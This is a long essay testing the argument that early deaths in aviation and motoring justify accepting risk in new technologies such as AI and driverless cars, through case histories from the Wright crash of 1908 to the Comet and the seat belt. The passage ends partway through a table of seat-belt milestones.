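# Learning from deaths in aviation and car history as a case for accepting risk in new technology

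## The argument from past deaths, and the terms needed to judge it

Flying and driving were very dangerous when they were new, and both are now far safer per mile travelled. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and early aeroplanes flew without common standards of design or training. Most of the safety rules and equipment arrived after people had died. People who want a new technology in use soon often cite this history. The precedent argument says that developers may release a new technology even if deaths are expected, because aviation and cars became safe that way. People now apply it mainly to driverless cars and advanced artificial intelligence, though a political scientist used a similar argument to defend nuclear power in 1979.

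The argument from past deaths is often made alongside the delay argument, which says that holding back a technology causes more deaths than its early faults would. The two sound alike in debate but rest on different facts.

### How its defenders put it

In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, gives the usual account of how flying became safer. He estimates that about 185,000 people have died in more than 89,000 civil aviation accidents since 1903. Investigators tried to reconstruct each accident and find its causes, and manufacturers and airlines then made changes. For example, some pilots crashed on landing because they forgot to lower the landing gear, so the industry installed warnings. A passenger on a US airline now has a less than 1 in 98 million chance of dying. Higgins thinks today's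 AI industry resembles aviation in its early, much less safe years.

Jason Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute and writes on the history of technology. In *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, an essay published by The Roots of Progress in June 2023, he argues that the Wright brothers could not have learned to control an aeroplane without building and testing one. No theory was good enough to guide them, and they had to throw out the published aerodynamic tables. They also could not make flying perfectly safe, and Orville Wright crashed in an early demonstration, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Commercial aviation reached its present safety record in small steps over decades.

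Neither Higgins nor Crawford says that deaths are acceptable now. Higgins calls learning from accidents necessary but "a heavy price to pay", and wants AI companies to copy what airlines did later. Since 1997, US airlines, unions and government agencies have pooled safety data, and they look for problems in flight recordings and anonymous reports before those problems cause a crash. Crawford admires the Wrights mainly for their caution, and would not claim that their pattern transfers directly to AI.

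Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, that airliners needed decades of fine-tuning to become very safe and that AI is in the same situation. He didn't mention deaths, but the magazine's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun also thought it would be stupid to build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on it without testing it first, so he may have been arguing more for patient engineering than for tolerating deaths.

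The car version is at least as common. In *Governing wildfires*, the patient advocate e-Patient Dave (2024) recalls telling a conference on medical AI that nobody would have got anywhere by banning cars until they had turn signals, windshield wipers, stoplights and guard rails. The first reader to comment asked how it would feel to have a relative among the victims of those early roads. He replied that people talk about guard rails today because of what happened without them. That is true, but it leaves open whether anyone could have put them up sooner. Fortune (2023) reported that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, made the same comparison in July 2023, saying that society adopted speed limits, safety standards and licences instead of banning cars. In the longer passage that OODA Loop reprinted, Gates places the first crash before any of the rules.

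The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) gave a general theory behind these remarks in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. He argued that without error there is no learning. "Pioneers pay the costs of premature development", he wrote, and later models improve because people used the early ones. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain. He thought a rule forbidding any trial without a guarantee against error would have stopped the steam engine.

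### Four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. To reach its conclusion it seems to need all of the following:

1. Safety followed the deaths: accidents brought about the changes that made flying and driving safer.
2. The deaths gave knowledge that nobody could have had more cheaply.
3. The new technology is similar to aircraft and cars in the ways that matter.
4. What people tolerated then, developers may impose now.

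The claim that deaths led to safer technology gains support when investigators trace an accident to a cause, someone fixes it, and accidents of that kind then become rarer. The landing-gear warning looks like such a case. A falling death rate is weaker evidence, because so much else was changing. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Crawford attributes safer roads to seat belts, air bags and anti-lock brakes, but also to traffic lights, divided highways, driver education, licensing and campaigns against drunk driving. Deaths prompted some of these changes, but others might have come anyway.

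The argument also has a selection problem. People cite aeroplanes and cars because they turned out well, and airships did not. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* quotes the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as saying that the Hindenburg fire destroyed interest in airships worldwide and left "a dead technology". Those deaths did not lead to a safe airship industry. Any estimate of how reliably deaths lead to safety has to include the technologies that killed people and then disappeared.

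Much of the argument's moral force comes from the premise that the knowledge could not have been gained with less harm, and Crawford's own examples considerably weaken that premise. The Wrights did learn by trial and error, but they arranged for most of the errors to be harmless. They spent years on gliders before adding a motor, sometimes flew the glider from the ground like a kite, kept low over soft sand, and built a wind tunnel to replace the bad tables. Crawford tells a similar story about fire. In the 1890s, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings, American insurers began to sponsor Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested products before people relied on them. Its engineers put building columns in a furnace while a hydraulic ram pressed down on them with the weight of many storeys. Before that, according to a history that Crawford quotes, the great fires "were the sole laboratories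 for severe tests". By 1923 Underwriters' Laboratories had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance.

The history of X-rays supports the opposite conclusion. At first nobody guessed that something people could neither see nor feel might injure them, and technicians who calibrated the machines with bare hands later had those hands amputated. It is hard to design a test for a hazard that no one has imagined, and simulation does not remove this difficulty. In Stanford University's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments* (2025), the aeronautics professor Mykel Kochenderfer recommends rigorous simulation followed by a limited release, as the driverless-car company Waymo did in San Francisco. But he concedes that there is no end to the simulations one could run, and no hard guarantee that the model is not missing something. Wildavsky went further and thought that trying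 to anticipate experience through research was also costly, and often much less reliable than experience itself.

One has to settle this premise case by case, by asking whether a test that was available and affordable at the time would have shown the fault. Where people already knew of the danger, a death taught little or nothing. The dangers of radiation were well known, for example, when the physicist Louis Slotin died at Los Alamos after a demonstration in which only a hand-held screwdriver kept a plutonium core from going critical.

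A new technology is similar to aviation and cars to the extent that it shares the features that let engineers learn from crashes. Crashes were visible and usually left wreckage to examine, and engineers could make the same repair to every other machine of the same type. Each crash was also small relative to the whole activity. Higgins's two totals work out at roughly two deaths per accident. A technology lacks some of these features if its faults are hidden or its first bad failure could be enormous.

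Defenders of trial and error mostly accept this limit. In the discussion under *Draft for comment*, an early version of an essay by Crawford on safety, one reader quoted Wildavsky at length. A reply largely agreed, but added that with existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, there is no way to learn or recover from a mistake. Wildavsky agreed in a later book, *Searching for Safety*, that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but held that resilience, the ability to recover and learn after things go wrong, is usually the better strategy. By January 2026, Gates was arguing for action before the first disaster. He warned that a non-government group might use open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon, and recalled, as Fortune (2026) reported, how much suffering better preparation for Covid would have prevented. LeCun accepted in 2023 that for people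 who believe the risks are existential the trade-off "is not a trade-off", but denied that the AI systems of that year posed any such risk. The disagreement is therefore more about how large the worst failure could be than about whether its size matters.

No accident record can establish the last premise, because it concerns what people may do to one another. The relevant facts are whether those at risk knew of the danger, whether they could refuse it, what they gained, and what they would have faced otherwise. The premise needs limits, because people who tolerated early cars also tolerated untested drugs, and hardly anyone would conclude that companies may sell such drugs now. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Crawford calls learning from disasters a reliable path to safety with one flaw, that people had to die first. Someone who might catch cholera any day,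 or break their neck falling off a horse, had less reason to worry about one more hazard. People now live with much less background danger and expect new technology to be safe from the start, which Crawford considers rational.

Wildavsky's best reply is that a second generation of a technology cannot learn from a first that never existed, so somebody has to take the early risks. That seems right, but it does not settle who should take them or whether anyone has to ask for their consent. Some risk analysts have tried to avoid the moral question by treating the risks a society already tolerates as a guide to what it finds acceptable, a method the engineer Chauncey Starr made well known.

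### The delay argument

The delay argument depends on four estimates rather than on a history of crashes: how many people die each year without the technology, how many of them it would save, how long the wait would be, and how many people its early faults would kill. The argument holds if waiting would lead to more deaths than it would prevent.

In *What happened to the idea of progress?* (The Roots of Progress, 2022), Crawford argues for taking such losses seriously. A static world is not necessarily safer than a changing one, and the harm done by caution is hard to see. The public blames regulators for approving harmful drugs, but seldom for blocking helpful ones. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls the people who die for lack of those helpful drugs the "invisible graveyard". Airport security may also cause deaths that are hard to see, if slower and less convenient flights push some travellers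 onto the roads, where more of them die.

Either argument can hold while the other fails. If a new kind of sports aircraft would save nobody's life, delaying it would cause no deaths, so the delay argument would not apply. The precedent argument, if its premises were true, would still permit the aircraft's release. If a driverless car already kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do, every month of waiting leads to more deaths. That would be true even if historians showed that better testing could have prevented every air crash of the last century.

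If a technology's faults show up only in use, nobody will discover them during a pause in which it isn't used, and they will still be there when the pause ends. If testing can find the faults, waiting saves some lives but loses others. Developers rarely have to choose between full release and none, because they can usually start with a few supervised users in one place.

### Counting deaths, and whose deaths they are

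Exposure is the amount of activity that carries the risk, such as miles driven, hours flown or passengers boarded. The fatality rate is deaths divided by exposure. The fatality rate and the number of deaths can move in opposite directions.

Suppose people in a country drive 100 million miles in a year and 10 of them die. Twenty years later, the fatality rate has halved to 5 deaths per 100 million miles, but exposure has tripled to 300 million miles, so annual deaths have risen from 10 to 15. Driving is twice as safe per mile, yet it kills more people than before. The rate is the relevant figure for the claim that a technology became safe, while the count shows how many lives were lost.

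The unit of exposure also matters. If most of the danger in flying is in take-off and landing, longer flights will lower the death rate per mile but not the rate per flight, even though no aircraft has become safer.

A risk is acceptable if the option that carries it is worth choosing over the alternatives, judged by a stated standard and for a stated group of people. No level of risk is acceptable by itself, and the same risk can stop being acceptable when a better alternative appears. When asked whether nuclear power was safe enough, Wildavsky wanted to know which other energy sources it was competing with, at prices people would pay.

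According to the letter, the real question is also who will bear what kinds of risk. The word "pioneers" obscures the differences between testers, customers and bystanders. Paid testers usually know the most about the danger, take a wage for it and can resign. Customers choose the trip and gain from it, but often know only what the seller has told them. Bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car, have agreed to nothing and may gain nothing. The Wrights risked their own lives for years before they took up passengers. If most of the dead were testers, the history would support a much narrower permission to impose risk than if many were children crossing the street.

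Different parts of the argument need different kinds of evidence. Case histories of aircraft and cars can show whether a repair followed a particular accident, and whether somebody could have learned the same thing from a test or a near miss, an event that could have caused an accident but did not. Statistical studies can separate the effect of those repairs from everything else that made travel safer. Company and regulator documents record what decision-makers knew and which deaths they expected. This helps in judging whether the same knowledge could have been gained with less harm, and what risks anyone may impose on others. Models of driverless cars, their record on the road, and natural experiments in which some patients got a medicine sooner than others can be used to estimate the harm caused by delay. Surveys and ethical analysis address whether people's tolerance of past deaths gives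 any permission to impose new risks. How closely a new technology resembles aircraft or cars has to be judged case by case, from how it fails and how far a failure can spread.

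## Case histories from aviation, 1908 to the 1950s

### Selfridge and the propeller

On 17 September 1908, Orville Wright took Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge up over Fort Myer, Virginia, while demonstrating his aeroplane to the US Army. The Army's contract paid a bonus for speed, so Wright had just fitted new propellers about four inches longer than the old ones. Flight Safety Foundation's *Propeller Failure Precipitated Wright Flyer Control Loss* (2003) recounts from the Army's accident report that a blade broke about four minutes into the flight and a wire bracing the tail tore loose. The aeroplane dived into the ground, and Selfridge fractured his skull. He died that evening, the first person killed in a powered aeroplane crash.

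The Army's investigator, Lieutenant Frank Lahm, concluded that vibration had made a propeller hit the wire. He issued his report in February 1909, five months after the crash, according to Smithsonian magazine (2018). Orville's brother Wilbur later inspected the wreck and found what had caused the vibration. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1909) told an engineer who had watched the crash that one blade of the right propeller had split lengthwise, flattened and stopped pushing. The other blade still pushed, so the propeller shook on its supports until the good blade hit the wire.

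Wilbur had tested the brothers' propellers in the workshop at more than twice the load they met in flight. But he had pressed on a small block laid against the hollow side of the blade, whereas air presses on the whole surface. The block kept the blade from flattening, which tended to prevent the failure the test should have revealed. He now saw he should have run the engine's full power through a single propeller on the ground.

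The Wright brothers thickened the blades at the weak point, reinforced them with canvas, and braced the propeller supports so that vibration could not push a blade into the wires. The Army accepted the revised design on 2 August 1909, ten and a half months after the crash.

Few deaths in aviation led so directly to a repair. Yet Wilbur himself said that a ground test with an engine and a propeller the brothers already had would probably have found the fault. He was judging with hindsight, and they had never had trouble with a propeller before. Still, Orville could have tried the new propellers without a passenger. The Army had also foreseen that the propelling machinery might fail, and its specification of December 1907 asked for a device to allow a safe descent if it did.

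The brothers had been much more cautious in their earlier work with gliders and with model wings in a wind tunnel. They flew more than 100 times in 1904, mostly for short distances over a pasture near Dayton, Ohio. They then enlarged the elevator and rudder and moved them farther from the wings, which made the machine more stable. They had several crashes in those years, but neither brother died and they carried no passengers. The engine test Wilbur described might have shown how a full-sized propeller would split, which a wind tunnel for model wings could not have done.

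### Safer per mile, with more deaths every year

Deaths rose quickly once many more people took up flying. In January 1914, New Zealand newspapers printed a cable from Paris with estimates of the miles flown and the deaths for each year from 1908 to 1912. The name "De Pagniat" in the cable almost certainly refers to Roger Dépagniat (1914), whose *Les martyrs de l'aviation* came out at about the same time.

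| Year | Miles flown | Deaths | Miles per death | Deaths per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1909 | 27,500 | 3 | 9,200 | 10.9 |
| 1910 | 600,000 | 29 | 20,700 | 4.8 |
| 1911 | 2,312,000 | 78 | 29,600 | 3.4 |
| 1912 | 12,500,000 | 140 | 89,300 | 1.1 |

The digitised texts of Dominion's *Figures of Flight* (1914) and Taranaki Daily News' *Aerial Navigation* (1914) give different totals for 1910, with 20 deaths in the first and 29 in the second. A magazine article from late 1911, reprinted in The Saturday Evening Post's *A Pilot Reflects, Then Grounds Himself*, supports the higher number. It counts 102 deaths since 1908, including 64 in the first ten months of 1911, which leaves 38 for the previous three years, compared with 33 in the table. Smithsonian magazine's *After Thomas Selfridge* lists the dead by name and matches the table's first two rows,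 with one death in 1908 and three in 1909.

The mileages are much less certain. Orville Wright alone flew for about four and a half hours between 9 and 12 September 1908, which is about 160 miles at the 36 miles per hour the Army had measured. The figure of 1,000 miles for the whole world that year is therefore a guess, and the 1908 rate is based on a single death. Even so, from 1909 to 1912 the distance flown per death rose almost tenfold, while deaths rose from 3 to 140.

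French figures also improve, but less steeply. The French Aero Club, quoted in *Dangers of Aviation*, a newspaper report of March 1912, put the 1911 rate in France at one death per 62,000 miles, about half the worldwide rate in the table. *Accidents and their Cause*, a chapter in a popular book of the period, gives the club's 1912 figure as one fatal accident per 92,000 miles. If the club was right, the distance flown per fatality in France rose by about half from 1911 to 1912, whereas the worldwide estimate implies that it tripled. This comparison is rough because the club's 1911 figure counts deaths and its 1912 figure counts fatal accidents. The club also reported one death for every 4,800 passengers carried in 1910 and one for every 12,000 in 1911, so longer flights alone don't explain the improvement.

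All these counts may be too low. Dépagniat's figures for five years total 251 deaths, while Early Aviators' *Aircraft Deaths* lists more than 1,000 names up to August 1914. The researcher Dave Lam compiled that list from old magazines and newspapers. Some of the gap must come from deaths in 1913 and 1914, and some from passengers and bystanders whom earlier lists may have missed.

### Faults that people already knew about

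The precedent argument was already in use by 1912. *Dangers of Aviation* summarises an article by John Ledeboer, a writer on flying machines, who asked whether progress in the air justified the accidents. He traced them to inexperienced pilots, weak structures and imperfect designs, and expected all three causes to disappear. He wrote that the necessary experience "could be gained only in flight", and that the accidents had therefore provided lessons of great value. But he also thought builders should easily be able to give control wires and levers an ample margin of strength. Since a builder can test a wire by hanging weights on it in a workshop, his account suggests that this fault, at least, could have been found without flying.

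*Accidents and their Cause* quotes the pilot Claude Grahame-White, who found it melancholy that so many of the deaths could have been avoided. He said the first men to fly had built or tested their own machines and were extremely careful, and a comparatively large share of them survived. Those who came next bought ready-made machines and flew them straight away, often without "this saving grace of caution". If he was right, many of the later pilots who died took risks that the pioneers had known how to avoid.

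A manufacturer could be slow to fix a flaw even after a crash had clearly exposed it. On 4 January 1910, Léon Delagrange died when the wings of his Blériot monoplane folded in a turn. Hubert Le Blon died on 2 April, when his Blériot failed in the same way. According to Smithsonian magazine, Blériot's company took another two years to modify the flawed wing.

Britain's first recorded air accident investigation followed in 1912, after a Flanders monoplane crashed from 200 feet at Brooklands, killing the pilot and his passenger. A Royal Aero Club committee blamed the pilot for a badly flown turn. It also thought he had probably been thrown forward onto the controls, and might have kept control if he had been strapped in. Seat harnesses are now compulsory for British military aircrew. *Predicting and Preventing the Next Accident*, a British defence safety paper, asks whether anyone could sensibly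 have predicted the need for them at the time.

Someone probably could have recognised the need for seat straps before the committee learned it from two deaths. Thaddäus Robl had fallen to his death from a Farman biplane in gusty weather in June 1910. That same year, Lieutenant Benjamin Foulois was learning to fly the US Army's first aeroplane in Texas, partly through letters from the Wrights, which gave *Kept Alive by the Postman* (Miller, 2002) its title. Foulois is usually credited with fitting a seat strap that year after he was nearly thrown out, and he seems to have learned the lesson from that near miss.

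### The Army's pushers

The US Army bought six Wright Model C pushers, aeroplanes with their propellers behind the wings. The first crashed during its acceptance trials on 11 June 1912, killing a Wright instructor and an Army lieutenant. This Day in Aviation's *9 February 1914* explains the weakness that later writers have found in the design. When the pilot raised the nose, the thrust of the propellers made it rise faster. The wings then stalled, losing lift, and the elevator lacked the power to pull the aeroplane out of the resulting dive.

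Orville Wright blamed the pilots for the Army's fatal crashes in the Wright Model C. Captain Arthur Cowan, who ran the Army's flying school at San Diego, thought the airplane was to blame, because the latest victims had been among the Army's best flyers. On 9 February 1914, Lieutenant Henry Post died in a Model C while descending from a record altitude. By then, 12 of the 48 officers the Army had ever assigned to aviation had died in crashes.

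The Army stopped flying its Wright machines within about a week of Post's death and condemned all the pushers at San Diego on 24 February, about twenty months after the first fatal crash of a Model C. But according to Early Aviators, Army flyers in Hawaii were reassembling a pusher that April.

By the end, the Army hardly needed another death to learn that something was wrong. It already owned some of the front-propeller aeroplanes that replaced the pushers. Laboratories in London, Paris and Göttingen were doing aerodynamic research, though the American government had no comparable laboratory. After the crashes prompted an inspection, the Secretary of War recommended that the San Diego school hire a competent aeronautical engineer.

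Two weeks after Post died, Charles Broadwick jumped from an aeroplane at the same school, at 1,150 feet, to demonstrate a pack parachute. It worked perfectly, and officers recommended buying some, but no record shows that the Army did. Parachutes became regular equipment on Army aeroplanes only after the First World War.

### The Air Mail and the first federal rules

The Post Office Department took over U.S. airmail from the Army in August 1918 and flew it with its own pilots. The department's successor, USPS (2016), counts 32 pilots who died carrying mail between 1918 and 1927, though other counts are slightly higher. The department hired about 200 pilots through 1925, according to USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department*, so roughly one in six died.

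The death rate did not fall steadily as pilots gained experience. Neatorama's *The Suicide Club* (2016), a popular account, gives one death per roughly 115,000 miles in 1919. In the service's third year, which ended in May 1921, the Post Office reported 19 deaths in about 1.3 million miles, or one per 69,000 miles. The later figure may include ground staff, but the Post Office itself blamed part of the increase on its new transcontinental route, which crossed more dangerous country.

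Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty* describes the circumstances of each death. A propeller struck a mechanic who was starting an engine. One pilot jumped from 200 feet at the first sign of fire. Another, Charles Lamborn, lost control in low fog in July 1919, and a third hit a tree that October while trying to land in poor visibility. Everyone involved knew that fog was dangerous, and within days of Lamborn's death the pilots went on strike over orders to fly in it.

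According to USPS, trial and error and the pilots' daily experience in all kinds of weather made the aeroplanes safer. The Post Office also marked its routes with lights for night flying and tested them with a transcontinental flight in August 1923. It could test the lights from the air one stretch at a time, and engineers could find out whether a beacon was bright enough without a pilot dying.

Until 1926, American federal law did not require a civilian pilot to hold a licence or an aeroplane to pass an inspection. The Air Commerce Act of that year made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, setting traffic rules and investigating accidents. Crashes helped persuade Congress, as did manufacturers and airlines who wanted the public to trust flying. Aero clubs had been testing pilots since before the First World War, and other countries already had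 similar rules. Britain had required licences and certificates of airworthiness since 1919.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. One broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta a year later, killing 43 people, and investigators blamed the weather. On 10 January 1954 another broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35. The airline grounded its Comets, and de Havilland made dozens of modifications based on guesses about what had gone wrong. Comets went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third broke up near Naples, killing 21. The authorities then withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

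Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the British government's aeronautical laboratory, put a complete Comet fuselage in a large tank of water. They repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin and let it out again to imitate the change in pressure on each flight. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would split rather than explode when it failed, preserving the evidence. Within weeks the cabin burst at the corner of an opening, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated loading had started a crack in the metal and made it grow, a process called fatigue. Wreckage recovered from the sea off Elba showed the same kind of failure. De Havilland redesigned the cabin with thicker skin and different windows, and the Comet returned to passenger service in 1958.

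A ground test found the fault, but only after the crashes had made people look for it. Engineers already knew about metal fatigue. Railway engineers had studied it in the nineteenth century, and in 1948 a fatigue crack in the wing had brought down an American airliner, killing 37 people. Before the Comet carried passengers, de Havilland tested a section of the cabin for only about 2,000 pressure cycles. In mid-1953, more than a year after passenger service began, it ran a fatigue test on the same section, which lasted about 16,000 more cycles. However, its engineers had earlier pumped that section up to twice its working pressure, which stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins of the Comets in service.

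Wilbur Wright had made a similar mistake with his propellers. In both cases a careful builder trusted a test whose set-up protected the weak point. This is good evidence for the defenders of trial and error, because de Havilland had no obvious reason to doubt its test, but it is weaker evidence that people had to die. The company could have tested a fresh cabin before the first passenger flight, at a small fraction of the eventual cost. And if the airline had kept the Comets grounded after Elba until the cause was known, the 21 people near Naples would not have died.

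### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. Investigators concluded that the crews had not seen each other in time.

Congress then paid for more radar, more controllers and better navigation equipment. Two more collisions followed in 1958, both between airliners and military jets. Later that year, a little over two years after the Grand Canyon collision, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency and gave it authority over civil and military air traffic.

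The deaths taught engineers and controllers very little. A committee of government and industry experts had drawn up a plan for radar-based traffic control in 1948, and another group had warned at the end of 1955 that traffic was outgrowing the system. Money and political will had been missing.

A defender of the precedent argument could reply that the reform still needed the deaths, which may well be true of Congress in the 1950s. But if people have to die before anyone will pay for a known remedy, they die because of neglect, not because the remedy had yet to be discovered. A developer who already knows of a fault and can afford to repair it could not use the Grand Canyon collision to excuse waiting.

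### From fly-fix-fly to system safety

Under the older approach, which engineers call fly-fix-fly, they put an aircraft into use, waited for something to fail, repaired the cause and flew again. This works tolerably well if each failure is small, investigators can find the cause, and the repair reaches the rest of the fleet before the same thing happens again. The repair to the Blériot wing did not reach the rest of the fleet in time, and in early 1954 investigators could not find the cause of the Comet's failure.

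The method was poorly suited to long-range nuclear missiles. A missile is destroyed the first time it flies, whereas an aeroplane can make hundreds of test flights. Each missile was also expensive, and its fuel could wreck the base around it. In December 1960 a fuelled Titan missile dropped back into its test silo in California and blew up. Four Atlas missiles exploded in their silos in 1963 and 1964. Because a missile has no pilot, investigators could not blame the pilot as Orville Wright and the Royal Aero Club had done.

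The US Air Force began to require system safety in its missile programmes in 1962, and the Defense Department adopted a common standard in 1969. Under this approach, engineers list the hazards of a design before it enters service and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They first try to remove a hazard from the design. If they can't, they add a safety device, then a warning, and rely on training and procedures only for the remaining risk. Some aircraft engineers had been asking for a similar approach since the 1940s.

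System safety still depends on experience, because engineers draw up their lists of hazards partly from old accidents. Those lists can also be wrong or incomplete. De Havilland had fatigue on its list but misjudged it. Still, the missile programmes weaken the claim that engineers have to learn about a new technology mainly from its disasters. Those programmes changed their method because they could not accept the losses that came with learning that way.

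### The accidents nobody retells

The best-known accidents in aviation history are mostly ones that led to a reform, which is why people remember them, so they cannot show how often a death leads to reform. Smithsonian magazine's list of the next nine people to die in aeroplanes after Selfridge, up to July 1910, is a less selective sample. The magazine connects only two of those deaths, Delagrange's and Le Blon's, with a later change in design. Among the other seven, newspapers called the cause of Eugène Lefebvre's crash unknown, and Antonio Fernández had mended a defective part with common twine, against his mechanic's advice. The article is not a study of reforms, so it may have left some out, but two in nine is a much lower share than the famous cases suggest.

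The selection also underrepresents lessons learned without deaths. Most histories mention the Wrights' wind tunnel because the Wrights became famous, but few describe the weak spar that someone broke under sandbags in a factory and then redesigned. A case history can connect a repair to a crash, but it can't show how many lives the repair saved.

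## Case histories from the car, 1900 to the 1990s

Investigators could examine early air crashes one at a time, but car crashes, which usually killed only one or two people, soon numbered in the thousands every year. In *The Modern Moloch*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, the historian Peter Norton puts the American death toll in 1923 at 17,000 to 18,000, three-quarters of them pedestrians. About half of the pedestrians who died in cities were children under 16. In *Street Rivals*, Norton (2007) estimates that probably well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic during the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. If deaths alone taught people how to make a technology safe, cars should have become safe quickly.

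### Who belonged in the street

Fast cars obviously endangered people on foot, and many city people wanted to slow them down. In 1906 the median state speed limit for city driving in America was ten miles per hour. Police could hardly enforce such limits, so campaigners asked for governors, devices that stop a car from going above a set speed. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for a local law requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The city's motor trade paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. Three years later, two-thirds of the police chiefs in a magazine survey still thought cities should require governors.

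Courts mostly took the pedestrian's side. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a New York traffic judge who said in 1923, "Nobody has any inherent right to run an automobile at all." Juries tended to make the driver pay, regardless of who was at fault. Bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to children who had died in the streets, and safety parades included cars dressed up as demons.

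Norton argues that the Cincinnati vote frightened the car industry into shifting the blame for accidents to pedestrians. Motor clubs promoted the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country person lost in the city. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and at a New York parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown who was playing a jaywalker. In January 1925 Los Angeles began to confine downtown pedestrians to crosswalks, under a code that other cities copied. The carmakers' trade association also set up a free accident service for newspapers. Reporters filled in forms about accidents, and the association decided who was at fault and sent back statistics. Before the first forms came in, George Graham, who ran the service, had already announced that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York magistrate, had noticed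 that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and he suspected "a smoke screen".

Other historians think Americans simply preferred cars, and advertising alone can hardly explain a margin of seven to one in Cincinnati. Norton's evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that what people learned from the deaths depended on who counted them. For a time, that was mainly a trade association with a stake in the results.

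In a later article, *Four Paradigms* (2015), Norton also rejects the idea that Americans of the 1920s were unusually tolerant of traffic casualties. They objected loudly, but they wanted to restrain drivers, and few thought of redesigning the car. A University of North Carolina guide, *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, labels the period from the 1920s to the 1960s "Control". Safety campaigns in those decades concentrated on road layout and the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians.

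### Finding out what a body can stand

The idea that a vehicle could protect people during a crash came largely from flying. In 1917 Hugh De Haven, a young pilot training in Texas, survived a mid-air collision and a 500-foot fall with two broken legs and a ruptured pancreas. Other pilots called it luck, but De Haven began to connect pilots' head injuries with the hard objects in their cockpits, as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader describes in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*.

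De Haven later collected newspaper cuttings about people who had survived falls, and in 1942 he published an analysis of eight falls from 50 to 150 feet. Without air resistance, the average force on a falling body as it stops is roughly its weight times the height of the fall, divided by the stopping distance. Someone who falls 100 feet and sinks six inches into soft earth feels about 200 times the force of gravity, or 200 g. De Haven concluded that people could survive that for an instant if the force was spread across the body.

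A car crash at 30 miles per hour is equivalent to a fall of about 30 feet. A person who stops over two feet, held by a belt while the front of the car crumples, decelerates at about 15 g. If an unbelted person's head hits a metal dashboard that gives by one inch, the head decelerates at about 360 g. De Haven concluded in the same paper that designers could prevent many injuries in aircraft and cars by changing seats, instrument panels and safety belts. He then ran a crash injury project at Cornell University until 1954.

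In 1947, after trials with dummies and animals, the US Air Force doctor John Stapp began testing the effects of violent braking on himself by riding rocket-powered sleds. On his last ride, in December 1954, he reached 632 miles per hour and stopped in about 1.4 seconds, with a peak deceleration of more than 40 g. Burst blood vessels in his eyes temporarily blinded him. The next year he invited car engineers to his base to discuss what he had learned, and the meeting became an annual conference on car crashes.

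Wayne State University in Detroit began studying impacts in 1939 and, according to Michigan Public (2014), was the first place to test cadavers. Jalopnik's *How Dead Bodies Save Lives Every Day On The Road* recounts that one of its engineers, Lawrence Patrick, took more than 400 sled rides and let a 22-pound pendulum hit him in the chest. His students volunteered for knee blows of up to 1,000 pounds of force. To study injuries no volunteer could survive, the team used bodies donated to science. At first, they dropped the bodies down an empty lift shaft to measure how much impact a skull could withstand.

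Patrick and Levine (1975), in *Injury to Unembalmed Belted Cadavers in Simulated Collisions*, found that the ribs of belted cadavers began to break at 30 miles per hour and the vertebrae between 30 and 40. Injuries varied widely with the age and condition of the body, which was a weakness of the method. Cadavers also can't brace themselves, so some abdominal injuries were probably worse than a living person would have had.

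Biomechanics researchers have estimated that each cadaver used in this work saved more than 60 lives. They were arguing for a better supply of cadavers, so the estimate may be generous, but even six lives per cadaver would be a good result. Animals died in some of the tests, and research on the dead raises questions of consent, for which *The ethics, applications, and contributions of cadaver testing in injury prevention research* (Lopez-Valdes, Mascareñas Brito et al., 2024) proposed guidelines. Still, the living people who took part knew the risks and could stop. By the mid-1950s, engineers had a fair idea of how to make a crash survivable, and they had not needed to wait for road deaths to learn it.

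### The seat belt

Pilots were using seat straps by 1910. The table lists the main steps in bringing seat belts into American cars, with the number of people who died on American roads in each of those years.

| Year | Step | US road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Nash offers lap belts as a factory option | 30,000 |
| 1955 | Roger Griswold and De Haven patent a belt for both lap and chest | 37,000 |
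| 1959 | Volvo starts selling cars with Nils Bohlin's three-point belt | 36,000 |
| 1961 | Wisconsin becomes the first state to require belts in new cars | 36,000 |
| 1968 | A federal rule requires belts in all new cars | 53,000 |
| 1984 | New York passes the first state law requiring people to wear them | 44,000 |

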